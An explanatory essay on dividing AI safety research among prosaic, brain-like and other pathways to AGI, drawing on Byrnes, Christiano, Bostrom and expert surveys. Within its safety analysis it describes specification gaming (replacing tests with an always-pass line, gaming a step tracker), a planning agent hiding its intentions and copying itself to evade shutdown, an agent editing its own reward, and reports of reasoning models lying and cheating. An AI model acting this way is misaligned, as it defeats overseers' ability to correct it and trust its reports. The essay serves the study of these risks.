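# Planning AI safety research across brain-like, prosaic and other pathways to AGI

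## The three categories and the claim that their probabilities hardly matter

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can figure things out and get things done across domains, as capable adults and groups of adults can. More than one research programme might lead to AGI, and their algorithms differ enough that safety work for one may be of little use for another. People planning AI safety research therefore have to decide what to study before they know which kind of AGI will be built. One way to organise that decision is to divide the possible designs into three categories. Prosaic AGI would come from extending today's machine learning, without new ideas about how intelligence works. Brain-like AGI would use algorithms that share the main ingredients of human intelligence. The third category, "other", covers everything else, including whole brain emulation (running a detailed simulation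 of an actual brain on a computer).

Steven Byrnes (2022) argued in *What's the problem & Why work on it now?* that people should prepare for all three categories and that, once they do, the probability of each hardly matters. This claim has practical consequences because the categories compete for the same researchers and money. Byrnes works on AGI safety at the Astera Institute, a foundation in California. The post opens his series "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety", and he has revised it several times, most recently in June 2026.

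### Basic terms

Byrnes uses the "general" in AGI to mean "not specific" rather than "universal", since no algorithm can solve every problem. An AGI would be general in the way that people are, who reached the moon without any evolved capacity for going there. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026) gives the example of an AGI that could write a business plan, found the company and grow it over several years to a billion dollars of annual revenue, with no human stepping in. Byrnes thinks today's systems fall far short of this. He does not draw an exact line between AGI and lesser systems, saying he has never needed one. A planner may have more need for one, because someone who thinks current systems are already close to the line will rate the prosaic category as much more likely than Byrnes does.

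Those current systems are mostly large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind today's chatbots. Engineers first train an LLM to predict text, then usually train it further with feedback and rewards. Training by reward is called reinforcement learning. Programmers write a rule that scores behaviour, and the algorithm shifts the system towards behaviour that scores well. For example, the game-playing program AlphaZero becomes very good at winning chess if the rule rewards wins, but would become very good at losing if the rule rewarded losses.

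Alignment is the effort to make an AI system try to do what the people responsible for it want. Byrnes works on a narrow version of the problem, in which one team building one AGI needs to be able to finish without causing an unintended catastrophe. His model is Enrico Fermi, who devised control rods before he started to build the first nuclear chain reaction. The comparison does not extend to Chernobyl, which happened because people did not follow best practices, even though engineers knew by then how to control a reactor.

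A pathway is a family of algorithms and methods by which AGI might arrive. The weight that a planner gives a pathway is the probability that it will be the one that leads to AGI. (Engineers also use "weights" for the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, which have nothing to do with this.)

### Where the categories come from

Lists of possible routes are older than the three-way division. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014), part of an online study guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), lists his five routes to minds that greatly exceed human performance in virtually every domain: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, improved biological cognition, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. Bostrom argues that having several routes makes it more likely that one of them succeeds. His article of the same year for The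 Conversation, *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, divides the AI route more finely. It includes "neuromorphic AI", which would borrow the brain's basic computational principles without the messy biology and is close to what Byrnes means by brain-like. The other four routes are a mathematical approach from first principles, a brute-force approach that relies on massive computing power, emulation, and the indirect route of enhancing human intelligence first.

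Bostrom wrote that nobody knew which route would succeed first, and he compared them mainly by how desirable they were. He preferred the mathematical route to neuromorphic AI because it was more likely to require programmers to understand what they were building. His article has no separate category for prosaic AGI, so a very large neural network would fall partly under brain inspiration and partly under brute force. He also expected work on emulation to contribute to neuromorphic AI before emulation itself succeeded, so his routes already overlapped.

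The prosaic category dates from November 2016, when the alignment researcher Paul Christiano published his essay "Prosaic AI alignment". He defined prosaic AGI as a system that can replicate human behaviour without qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. He singled it out because developers who need no conceptual breakthrough may finish building AGI knowing scarcely more about alignment than they did at the start. If AGI does need a breakthrough, that breakthrough may also show how to align it, so waiting has some appeal.

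Christiano assumed that reinforcement learning would be the most likely training method, and he illustrated the danger with an automated organisation that learns to maximise its profit. It might sell cheaper goods, but it might also influence government policy or extort its rivals, because profit is easier to score than the wishes of shareholders. He concluded that prosaic AGI should probably be the largest focus of alignment research, though he did not claim that it was the most likely kind of AGI. His essay contrasted two kinds of AGI, one built with known methods and one built from a much deeper understanding of intelligence, which some researchers thought a safe design would require.

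Byrnes's brain-like category is the part of non-prosaic AGI in which code does what human intelligence does "for the same underlying reasons", whether its programmers reverse-engineered the brain's tricks or reinvented them independently. The code need not imitate individual neurons or produce consciousness, and it can leave out much of the brain. Byrnes points to highly intelligent people born without a sense of smell, and to people born without a cerebellum who hold down jobs. He expects brain-like AGI to look like an ordinary machine-learning project, in which people write a learning algorithm and the algorithm then builds a large, complicated model from experience. Emulation falls outside the category because it copies an actual brain.

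Christiano defines prosaic AGI by how many new ideas its builders needed, and Byrnes defines brain-like AGI by which ingredients the finished algorithm contains, so a single design could in principle be both. What counts as prosaic also changes over time, because "today's methods" meant something else in 2016.

### The guesser of 1870

Byrnes defends his three-way split with an analogy. Someone in 1870 guessing what human flight would look like could reasonably have said "something like birds", "something like today's best airships", or "neither of those". Birds correspond to brain-like AGI because they are nature's working example, and airships correspond to prosaic AGI because they were the best machines of the day.

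Each guess turned out partly right. The Wright brothers drew extensively on large soaring birds but left out the flapping. They used propellers, which airships already had, and added many ingredients of their own. Byrnes calls this a single but suggestive example.

The analogy supports the advice to keep all the options in view, since a guesser who had dismissed any of them would have missed part of the answer. It gives less support to the idea that the odds do not matter, because nobody in the story has to divide a budget among birds, airships and the unknown. The story's ending also casts doubt on assigning probabilities to the categories at all, because probabilities that add up to 100% suit a contest with one winner, and the aeroplane was a mixture. If AGI is also a mixture, a planner will care less about which category wins and more about which ingredients recur. A safety engineer of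 1870 would have had much more to tell the Wrights after studying propellers than after studying only gas bags.

### A threat to prepare for

Byrnes has devoted his career to making brain-like AGI safe, and he expects that it will probably kill everyone. He treats it as a threat model, meaning a description of a danger that is specific enough to prepare against. The June 2026 revision of his post adds a section to correct the common assumption that he must be enthusiastic about brain-like AGI. He writes that someone who works on the safety of rocket engines probably loves rockets, but that he is more like an earthquake engineer, who prepares for earthquakes without loving them because they will come whether anyone wants them or not.

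Byrnes's pessimism comes from his view of how such a system would acquire its motives. He holds that the human brain runs a form of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has yet invented in software. A learned model predicts consequences (if you jump in the lake, you will be wet, then cold), and innate rewards make some of them attractive. All human desires, including compassion, come directly or indirectly from those rewards. A brain-like AGI would also have a reward function, but its programmers could choose any function they liked. Nobody knows which one would make the system care whether people live or die, and he expects the wrong choice to make it callously indifferent. A brain-like AGI would therefore share the brain's learning machinery but not necessarily human values. Bostrom's book had raised a similar possibility, that an AI copying only a few key insights from the brain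 might be very unlike a human.

A planner can assign a high probability to brain-like AGI without recommending that anyone build it, just as a seismologist can forecast an earthquake without wanting one. But unlike earthquake research, which does not cause earthquakes, published research on brain algorithms could help someone build brain-like AGI. Byrnes accepts that people have some choice over which kind of AGI arrives, and he wants researchers to deliberately speed up the better options.

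### The wording of the claim

Byrnes says that all three categories are likely enough to deserve contingency planning. He later adds that if the attitude is to do safety research "for all three possibilities, just in case", then "it's not all that decision-relevant what probability weights we put on each". He hedges this second claim with "I guess", and then discusses the probabilities anyway, for fun.

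The claim applies only if each category is likely enough to be worth preparing for "just in case". Byrnes gives an example where this condition fails. In the July 2024 version, he wrote that if prosaic AGI were about five years away, there would almost certainly be no need to think about brain-like AGI or any other programme, though he called that an awfully big "if". By his reasoning, a planner who believes prosaic AGI is that close should drop the other two categories. When the condition does hold, the claim is that finer differences in probability don't matter, such as whether brain-like AGI is given 30% or 60%.

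"Do all three" also doesn't specify how much research each category should get, only that each should get some. It is consistent with an even split and with a field that has 98% of its people in one category and 1% in each of the others. The categories' probabilities could still matter a good deal in choosing between those two.

Byrnes has changed only an exclamation mark in the sentence across revisions, but he has changed the arguments around it. In 2024 he wrote that scaling up the most popular models, with no further insight, would "probably not" produce AGI. By June 2026 he had rewritten that answer, along with his replies to people who think brains are too complicated to learn from and to people who doubt that neuroscientists will invent AGI. He kept his advice the same, which makes sense if the claim is right.

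### Who is planning

Elsewhere in the same post, Byrnes objects to people who say that "we" will simply stop building AGI if it proves too dangerous. He asks who "we" is, given that thousands of researchers around the world disagree about practically everything. His own claim also uses "we", and whether it holds may depend on who that is.

A researcher choosing a career can rarely follow the advice literally, because serious work on one category takes years. Suppose, using invented numbers, that prosaic AGI has a probability of 50%, brain-like AGI 30% and the rest 20%, and that work on one category is worthless for the others. If the options are otherwise equal, the researcher picks prosaic AGI and has a 50% chance of doing work that is never useful. If the first two probabilities were swapped, the researcher would pick brain-like AGI instead. But if 100 researchers were divided in proportion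 to the probabilities, the swap would move only 20 of them, and if they were divided evenly, it would move none.

Career choices also depend on skill, interest and how crowded a topic is. Even so, Byrnes's account of his own choice suggests that the probabilities of the categories matter too. His diplomatic reason for working on brain-like AGI is that people should prepare for any plausible algorithm, which would justify work on any of the three categories. His less diplomatic reason favours his own category specifically, and it is a judgement about probability: he expects LLMs and similar models to plateau before they become very powerful and dangerous.

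A funder can come closer to doing all three by dividing a budget. But a grant adds to what other people already fund, so the funder should consider its marginal value, meaning the benefit of one more researcher or dollar given present spending. A funder who thinks prosaic AGI is the most likely outcome might still do more good elsewhere if prosaic safety already has plenty of money. The probabilities then matter only in combination with information about who is already working on what. A funder who can support only two people has nearly the same problem as the researcher.

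Byrnes's advice best fits the field as a whole, but nobody makes decisions for the whole field. Its division of labour results from the separate choices of researchers, funders and companies. Byrnes complains that people in AI research and development pick whatever direction will bring them a job, a promotion, a profit or a prestigious publication. Safety researchers face some of the same incentives. Even if they all agreed that all three categories deserve work, they could still end up in the same one because each chooses separately.

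## Deciding which category a design belongs to

Researchers who choose their work separately can spread themselves across the three categories only if they agree on which designs belong in each. The definitions leave room for disagreement, partly because neuroscientists have not agreed on the main ingredients of human intelligence. It can be more useful for a planner to ask about properties that change what safety researchers have to do. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes relies on four such properties to explain why brain-like AGI would be more dangerous than an LLM: what trains the system's behaviour, whether it has an explicit reward function, whether it plans with a learned model of the world, and whether it keeps learning while in use.

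### Four properties that change the safety problem

Asking why a system does anything competent helps to show what trains its behaviour. For an LLM, Byrnes's answer is 99% "because a human would write something like that in similar circumstances". In the first stage of training, an LLM that is trained on a text where the next letter is "a" becomes more likely to write "a" in that context, so an observation turns directly into a behaviour. By contrast, a person who watches a skateboarder learns what skateboarding looks like but takes it up only if they want to, and they may want to less if they despise the skateboarder.

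Imitation makes safety easier. Kind behaviour in human writing is rarely the first step of a betrayal, so a system that copies human writing mostly copies kindness that lasts. A system whose behaviour comes entirely from reward does not inherit this kindness. Byrnes imagines such a system watching a man, Ahmed, queue for ice cream. It learns that queueing leads to ice cream, which is useful if it already likes ice cream, but it has no reason to fit in with the queue or to care about Ahmed. Byrnes expects the system to treat people as one more mechanism to exploit, unless its programmers find a reward function that prevents this.

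Many systems learn from both imitation and reward, and it is hard to say in what proportion. Byrnes offers "somewhat-made-up" numbers for an LLM asked for a difficult proof. Its chance of success is 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1% after it has learned to predict text, 1% after training on feedback about its answers, and 30% after training with rewards for answers that a program can check. Text prediction accounts for 47 of the about 49.5 factors of ten by which the chance improves, or 95%, but only 0.1 of the 30 percentage points. Byrnes prefers to count in factors of ten because he sees the later stages as selecting among patterns that the model already has. Neither count measures how far the later training has changed what the system will do when nobody is checking, which is what a safety researcher most needs to know.

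A reward function causes trouble because systems find unintended ways to score well, which researchers call specification gaming. One program paused a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing. A coding system rewarded for passing tests can replace the tests with a line that always reports success. Byrnes thinks specification gaming will be a much bigger problem for brain-like AGI than for chatbots, because the reward function would have to build all of the system's desires from scratch, and the system would learn from the code as written, even where it differs from what the programmers intended.

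To categorise a design, a planner should ask how much of the system's ability depends on optimising hard for reward. The presence of a reward function isn't enough to separate the categories, since LLM developers use them too. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second network learns to predict the ratings, and the predicted ratings serve as rewards. Byrnes calls RLHF a "gentle thumb on the scale". Developers penalise the LLM for drifting far from its earlier behaviour, because hard optimisation can reduce its output to something like the word "bean" repeated endlessly. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI, by contrast, to get its competence from hard optimisation.

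A system that plans with a learned world model predicts the results of its actions before it takes them. In actor-critic designs, an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates how much reward they will bring. The critic learns from past rewards, so it can be wrong about a plan unlike anything the system has tried. People's learned values can also differ from what their brains reward. Many people refuse an addictive drug that their brain would strongly reward, and some alcoholics take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant. Byrnes compares taking disulfiram to an agent editing its own reward function, which would make it hard for programmers to work out what the agent will end up trying to do.

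Planning also undermines the usual way of fixing mistakes, in which programmers train an agent, switch it off when it misbehaves, change something and try again. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), a reply to two reinforcement learning researchers, Byrnes argues that this will work well for years and then fail abruptly, because an agent that plans well enough will prepare for a possible shutdown, much as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. It might hide its intentions while it copies itself to other computers.

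Whether a system keeps learning after release affects how long a safety test stays valid. If developers fix a model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside its network) before release, they can test the same model that customers will use, but if the parameters keep changing, the system may come to differ from the one that passed. It also becomes harder to supervise. After an AGI has spent six months working out a strategy for a new company, a supervisor can't easily judge one of its decisions without learning most of what it has learned. Constant learning has one safety benefit, which is that new rewards correct the critic as soon as the agent tries something unfamiliar. However, that correction comes too late for irreversible actions and never comes for actions that the agent deliberately avoids.

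### Byrnes's single test

Early in Byrnes's series, a reader asked whether he would call a predictive coding network or a neural Turing machine brain-like or prosaic. In a predictive coding network, each layer predicts the activity of another and passes on its errors. A neural Turing machine is a network with a separate memory that it can read from and write to. Byrnes answered that these details were mostly too low-level to matter for safety. Whether engineers trained a neural Turing machine by showing it correct answers or by giving it rewards would matter a great deal, and much more than whether they swapped it for a predictive coding network.

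His best single test is whether a design is an actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning algorithm, which combines three of the four properties: training by reward, a reward function, and planning with a learned model. If a design passes, there is a good chance that some of his safety work applies to it, and if it fails, there probably isn't. He was no more definite than that because the term covers perhaps a thousand models that work in a thousand different ways. He made the same comparison in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished* (2022), where he specified a critic that tracks several kinds of value at once.

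A design can pass this test without being brain-like AGI. MuZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2019, learns a model of a game and uses it to plan its moves. Byrnes thinks brain-like AGI will have more in common with MuZero than with LLMs as far as safety goes, but he means a relative of MuZero that nobody has invented yet. If someone reached AGI just by enlarging MuZero, the result would also fit Christiano's definition of prosaic AGI, since it would need no new ideas. The test is most useful for deciding which body of safety research to consult, and it works for that even when the design's category is unclear.

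### Four designs

The table applies the four properties to four designs. The last column gives the best fit, and each one is open to dispute.

| Design | What trains its behaviour | Explicit reward function | Plans with a learned world model | Keeps learning in use | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM agent with heavy reinforcement | Imitation, then reward | Yes, applied after imitation | Partly, through written reasoning | Through notes, usually with fixed parameters | Prosaic |
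| Agent that learns from experience | Mainly reward | Yes, adjusted by users | Probably | Yes | Brain-like |
| World-model planner | A cost to be minimised | Yes, as a cost | Yes | Optional | Brain-like |
| Whole brain emulation | The copied brain's own learning | Yes, copied from the brain | Yes | Yes | Other |

**An LLM agent trained heavily by reinforcement** starts as a text predictor, gets rewards for solving problems that a program can check, and then acts through tools such as a web browser or a command line. In 2025 Byrnes still thought that such models got their abilities mainly from imitation. He thought this might change if developers scaled up the reward training, and that people should then worry more about deception. He argued that RLHF can't distinguish kindness that will last from kindness that will end when an opportunity arises, so it leaves the ratio between them unchanged,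 while rewards for success by any means shift the ratio towards the second kind. As evidence he cited informal reports from heavy users that the newer "reasoning" models lied and cheated more than their predecessors, though he attributed some of the cheating to faulty training environments that developers could repair.

People also disagree about whether these agents learn while in use. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that written notes and longer context (the text a model can take into account at once) will give LLMs a quite useful form of continual learning over 2026 and 2027. But one model it describes, Kimi K2.5, kept bringing up an irrelevant note about an apple. Byrnes doesn't accept notes as a substitute for continual learning. In the discussion under his post *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), he proposed training an LLM on text with all linear algebra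 removed, then giving it linear algebra textbooks to read. He predicted that it would fail at questions that went beyond the books.

Each time an LLM produces a piece of text, it passes everything in its context through a fixed number of layers. Byrnes argues that one pass has too few steps to work through a long chain of new concepts that build on each other, as eigenvectors build on matrices. Notes don't help, in his view, because the model has to make sense of them in one pass too. A student would take weeks to learn the same concepts from books, but her brain would change as she read.

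A commenter answered that writing carries a model's conclusions from its last layers back to its first, so reinforcement could teach the model to write explanations that it can absorb quickly. The commenter agreed that existing models were bad at this, but doubted that automating AI research would require learning as deep as a new branch of mathematics. According to Byrnes, nobody had run the experiment, so the exchange doesn't settle what LLMs can learn this way.

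A planner can sort the design without waiting for an answer, because notes and changing parameters raise different safety problems. Supervisors can read and delete an agent's notes, though they may misunderstand them. A change spread over billions of parameters is much harder to inspect. Some cases are intermediate. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* imagines a company that collects records of successful coding sessions and trains them into a new model every month. The parameters would change only between releases, so the company could test each version before customers got it. Another commenter pointed Byrnes to a method from the company Sakana that turns a document into a small parameter update almost at once. He said this wasn't "real" continual learning either, but it would shorten the time available for testing.

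In their 2025 chapter "Welcome to the Era of Experience", the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed agents that would gain superhuman abilities mostly by acting and seeing what happened. Rewards would come from measurable quantities, such as exam results or energy consumption, and users would steer them. For a user who wanted help with fitness, a neural network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps into a single score, then adjust the formula according to how satisfied the user was.

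In his reply, Byrnes accepts the forecast that powerful AI will look like this but rejects the claim that users could steer it. The agent might raise the step count by strapping the tracker to a paint shaker, or by forcing the user to exercise on pain of death. Both are examples of specification gaming, and he treats the whole design as having the safety problem he studies. The design can count as brain-like even if Silver and Sutton didn't copy the brain, because his definition of brain-like AGI includes independent reinvention. Its ability to learn while in use also fits the category. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says that all learning is continual and that the field is strange for needing a special term for it.

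The design becomes ambiguous if engineers start with an LLM and then add learning from experience. The agent would begin with habits copied from people and might gradually lose them. It could start out close to prosaic AGI and become close to brain-like AGI over several years, without any change to its code. The proposal also relies on methods that reinforcement learning researchers already use, so it might count as prosaic from the start by Christiano's definition.

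Yann LeCun proposed a **world-model planner** in "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" (2022). A learned model predicts the results of possible actions, and the system chooses the actions with the lowest predicted cost. A cost is a reward with the sign reversed, so specification gaming is again a risk. Byrnes groups LeCun's proposal with Silver and Sutton's and has written a similar reply to it.

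This case shows why the question about training has to be specifically about behaviour. World models and LLMs both learn by predicting observations, and prediction might use most of the computing power in both. But an LLM writes the words it predicts, whereas a world model's prediction that a person will share food only gives the planner information about that person. Someone who looked only at the bulk of the training would put the two systems in the same category and wrongly expect the planner to have picked up human habits. The design leaves open whether the model keeps learning after release. If engineers freeze it, they avoid some of the drift that worries Byrnes, but they still have to choose a cost function.

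**Whole brain emulation.** If Byrnes is right about the brain, a faithful emulation has all four properties, and its reward function sits mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. It would pass his single test, yet he excludes it from the brain-like category because its reward function is copied from a human, whereas programmers have to choose one for a brain-like AGI. Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of humans have innate social drives that make them care about other people and follow norms. Safety researchers working on emulation would therefore have less need to design those drives and more need to check that the copy had preserved them.

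An incomplete emulation could belong to either category. If engineers copied the cortex, where Byrnes thinks much of human learning happens, but wrote their own replacement for the hypothalamus, they would face the full brain-like AGI problem. The same would be true if they copied the whole brain and then edited its drives to get a more obedient worker. To sort emulations correctly, a planner therefore needs to ask both whether there is a reward function and who chose it.

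### Hybrids and a moving boundary

In the July 2024 version of *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, Byrnes wrote that if deep neural networks turned out to lack something important for intelligence, somebody would probably add a component that supplied it. He added that people could then have a "pointless semantic debate" about whether the result was still prosaic.

How a design's parts fit together is important, even if the debate over its name may be pointless. Suppose engineers join an LLM to a planner that learns from reward. If the planner only chooses among actions that the LLM suggests, the LLM's training on human writing still limits what the system does, though a strong enough planner might pick out the worst suggestions. If the LLM only predicts consequences and the planner can choose any action, that limit disappears. Research on LLMs is therefore a much better guide to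 the first arrangement than to the second.

The boundary between the categories has also moved. The 2024 version divided the ingredients of brain-like AGI into three groups: those found in all popular machine learning, such as learning algorithms; those found in only part of it, such as reinforcement learning and explicit planning; and those that seemed mostly or totally absent. Byrnes's example of the third group was the ability to form thoughts like "I'm going to the store", which combine immediate actions, predictions and flexible plans inside a model that supports causal reasoning. After a reader asked whether an LLM agent that plans by writing out its reasoning might already do this, Byrnes deleted the whole passage, saying that something like it was true but would take work to pin down.

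In his replacement, from March 2026, he says that some of his assumptions also hold for existing algorithms, but that the whole package, including how the parts connect, is an architecture nobody has invented. He didn't concede that LLM agents have the missing ingredient, but the new wording is harder to check. A planner with a list of missing parts could watch them appear one at a time, but if the difference lies in the whole combination, existing systems could acquire many of the parts without anyone being able to say when they had become the new architecture. In the meantime, a planner can at least observe the four properties, for example by checking whether a company has started to let its models' parameters change in use.

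### How many pathways there could be

A more basic objection is that three categories are far too few. In an online discussion among effective altruists about AI safety grants, one sceptic wrote that people had proposed at least five pathways to AGI and that the grants were relevant to at most one. The sceptic added that five was arbitrary and that the real number might be a hundred, a million or infinity. The sceptic also claimed that if a theory of the mind took only 100 bits to write down, there would be 10,000 candidates, but the correct figure is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, which makes the objection look stronger. Safety work based on the wrong theory might be useless or even harmful, so the sceptic preferred to fund basic science until researchers understood how minds work.

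A planner needs only as many categories as there are different kinds of safety work, and preparation doesn't always depend on the details that separate one theory from another. The sceptic compared the situation to a threat from fundamental physics. If the universe might suddenly end, nobody could prepare without knowing which theory was correct, and string theory alone allows 10⁵⁰⁰ versions or more. Byrnes's answer about neural Turing machines applies here. Two AI designs can differ in thousands of ways and still need the same safety work, because both learn their behaviour from a reward function that nobody knows how to write.

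Four yes-or-no properties allow at most 16 combinations, however many theories there are, and researchers don't have to treat these as 16 separate projects. A way to supervise systems that keep learning, for example, would help with every such design, regardless of what trains it. The number of research problems therefore grows with the number of properties, much more slowly than the number of designs. But if a planner splits money equally among categories, the number of categories determines each one's share, so the planner has to justify that number first.

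This reply assumes that the planner has found the properties that matter. It works best for the prosaic and brain-like categories, whose members share some known features. Designs in the "other" category are grouped together only because they don't fit elsewhere, and one that nobody has thought of could depend on a property that isn't on anyone's list. Whole brain emulation already required an extra question about who chose the reward function. The sceptic's case for basic science is strongest for the "other" category, since a planner can't commission specific safety work for a design that nobody can describe.

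## Assigning probabilities to the pathways

A planner should assign each of the three categories a probability of reaching AGI first, assuming AGI arrives at all, and these probabilities should add up to 100%. The "other" category needs a probability too, even though the most important design in it may be one that nobody has described. Hardly any published estimates are for exactly this event, so a planner who wants to use them first has to work out what event each one refers to.

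### Numbers from Christiano and Byrnes

Christiano wrote in 2016 that there was a "reasonable chance (>10%)" that people would build prosaic AGI. He only needed a figure large enough to justify working on the problem, so he gave a lower bound rather than his best estimate. He saw no convincing argument against the possibility, and he thought that learning algorithms with lots of data and computing power had done surprisingly well over the previous 30 years, compared with methods that required programmers to understand how to think. He also guessed that someone in 1990, if forced to write down a concrete way that AGI might work, could easily have put 10–20% on the methods he was calling prosaic. He wrote this before the arrival of the LLMs that now make up most of the prosaic category, so his 10% is not a current estimate.

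Byrnes gives a much higher number for his own category. In *What's the problem & Why work on it now?* he puts the probability at well over 50% that people will have AGI brain-like enough for his series to be very relevant, and then adds "But who knows, really." His threshold is whether his safety work would apply, so the figure includes systems that other people would call prosaic, such as a more capable relative of MuZero. It also has no date and doesn't require brain-like AGI to come first, because Byrnes is asking what people will eventually end up with. Someone could agree with him and still give the brain-like pathway a weight close to zero, if they were sure that an LLM would reach AGI first and brain-like AGI would follow ten years later.

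His reasons also bear more on whether brain-like AGI is possible than on when it will come. A brain-like algorithm can by definition do everything that human intelligence can do, so nobody has to wonder whether this route leads to AGI, only whether people will find the algorithm and be able to run it. Some people doubt that they will find it because neuroscientists aren't trying to invent AGI. In the 2024 version of his post, Byrnes answered that several leading ones are, including Dileep George, Randall O'Reilly and Jeff Hawkins. Others think that computer chips can't compete with neurons, and he answers them with an electricity bill. The brain runs on about 20 watts. A server that used 1,000 times as much power would use 20 kilowatts, which at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour costs $2 an hour, far below the minimum wage of $14.25 where he lived. (He had originally written 10,000 times, until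 a reader, Adam Gleave, pointed out that the bill could then exceed the wage.)

Byrnes hedges heavily when he gives a date. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* he expects superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, or maybe later or sooner. *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)* (2025), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, presents his view that brain-inspired approaches might be the most plausible route to AGI. That is a weaker claim than "well over 50%", since the most plausible of three routes could have a probability of only 34%.

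### Overlapping categories

Because the categories overlap, a planner who estimates each one separately can easily end up with a total above 100%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she gives prosaic AGI 50%, brain-like AGI 60% and other designs 20%, for a total of 130%. Dividing each number by 1.3 to bring the total to 100% gives about 38%, 46% and 15%, but this cuts the estimate for other designs by about a quarter, even though that category was never part of the overlap.

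She would do better to ask where the extra 30% came from. She may have counted agents like Silver and Sutton's, which learn from experience using existing methods, as both prosaic and brain-like. Her real view would then be 20% for designs that are only prosaic, 30% for both, 30% for only brain-like, and 20% for neither. If the designs in the overlap mainly need the safety work that Byrnes does, she can plan for them as brain-like, and the weights become 20% prosaic, 60% brain-like and 20% neither. The prosaic weight is then about half of what she got by rescaling.

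Estimates from different people need the same care. Christiano's 10% and Byrnes's 50% don't leave 40% for everything else, because a single system could fulfill both predictions.

### Surveys of researchers

Asking many researchers might seem a way around the quirks of any one of them. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a questionnaire that they sent to four groups in 2012 and 2013. They defined high-level machine intelligence as AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and asked which research approaches "might contribute the most" to it. Respondents could tick as many of the 17 options as they liked. These were some of the results:

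| Approach | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Very large datasets | 35.5% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Brain algorithms found by computational neuroscience | 42.0% |
| Emulation of a whole brain | 29.0% |
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Architectures that combine several mental abilities | 42.0% |
| Systems based on logic | 21.3% |
| Methods completely unknown at the time | 32.5% |
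| Nothing will ever work | 17.8% |

The 42% for computational neuroscience is the share of respondents who ticked that box, not the probability of brain-like AGI. The percentages add up to more than 470%, so the average respondent ticked nearly five boxes. Several approaches can contribute to one system, and today's LLMs combine neural networks, large datasets and faster hardware. They also rely on the transformer, a network design introduced in 2017, so someone who ticked "completely unknown" in 2013 could also claim to have been right.

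The result also depends on who replied. Müller and Bostrom got answers from 170 of 549 people, and 72 of the respondents had attended conferences on AGI that they organised or hosted in Oxford. In that group, 46% ticked whole brain emulation, compared with none of the 29 respondents from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors. Müller and Bostrom attached little significance to the particular options, and included the question partly to get people thinking about what high-level machine intelligence would involve before asking them for dates.

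Their paper also reports an older poll relevant to the brain-like pathway. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, the organisers asked when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought on a machine. Of 110 answers, 11% said within 10 years and 14% said between 11 and 25 years, so about a quarter expected this knowledge by 2031. Another 40% said it would take more than 50 years, and 14% said never. Even this poll isn't quite a forecast for brain-like AGI, because engineers might reinvent the brain's methods without understanding the brain.

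A more recent survey comes closer to measuring opinion on the prosaic pathway. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, convened a panel of 24 experienced researchers from summer 2024 to spring 2025, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). The panel also surveyed the wider field, asking how likely it was that scaling up current approaches would achieve AGI. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". Of the survey's 475 respondents, 67% worked in universities and 19% in companies.

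The panel's question covered all current approaches, though people often retell the result as a verdict on LLMs, as in The Decoder's headline *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. But the question was narrower than the prosaic category because it was about scaling, while prosaic AGI can include new training tricks and new combinations of known methods. A respondent could therefore expect scaling to fail and still expect prosaic AGI.

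The survey counted people and did not average their probabilities, so it is also a mistake to subtract 76% from 100% and give prosaic AGI a weight of 24%. If everyone else thought scaling was likely to work, the same survey result could reflect very different average probabilities. The average would be about 18% if "unlikely" meant 5% to the sceptics and "likely" meant 60% to the rest, but about 50% if the words meant 40% and 80%.

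The sample may be less representative than its size suggests. AAAI (2025) let respondents choose which topics to answer questions on. Only 31% chose to answer those on embodied AI (systems that act in the physical world), and the report warns about self-selection. If the AGI questions were also optional, the 76% could come from far fewer than 475 people, perhaps those with the strongest opinions.

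### Forecasts from panels and prediction sites

Forecasters usually give probabilities, but few have given them for pathways to AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey from April and May 2026. (Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events.) The institute asked which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040, but the published highlights give dates for AGI without breaking them down by pathway.

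A question on the prediction site Metaculus looks more relevant. In *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024), 19 forecasters put the chance at 98% that transformers would still lead most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. This gives limited support to prosaic AGI, because the question covers less than three years from its opening and transformers could lead the benchmarks in 2027 without ever reaching AGI. The transformer is also the kind of low-level detail that Byrnes considers mostly irrelevant to safety. Engineers could use one inside an LLM, or inside a brain-like agent as its model of the world.

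Even professional forecasters mix up questions of this kind. In an early round of its expert panel, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI most closely matched a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%, and the institute's report presented it as a probability. But a panelist who expects 23% of the panel to choose the scenario could still be almost certain that the majority won't. In the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, a reader objected that nobody had asked the panelists for a probability, and the institute then changed the wording.

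An average also hides how much the experts differ. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the total variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. A planner who borrows a weight from one respected person therefore leaves out much of the uncertainty, and could get a very different weight from someone equally qualified.

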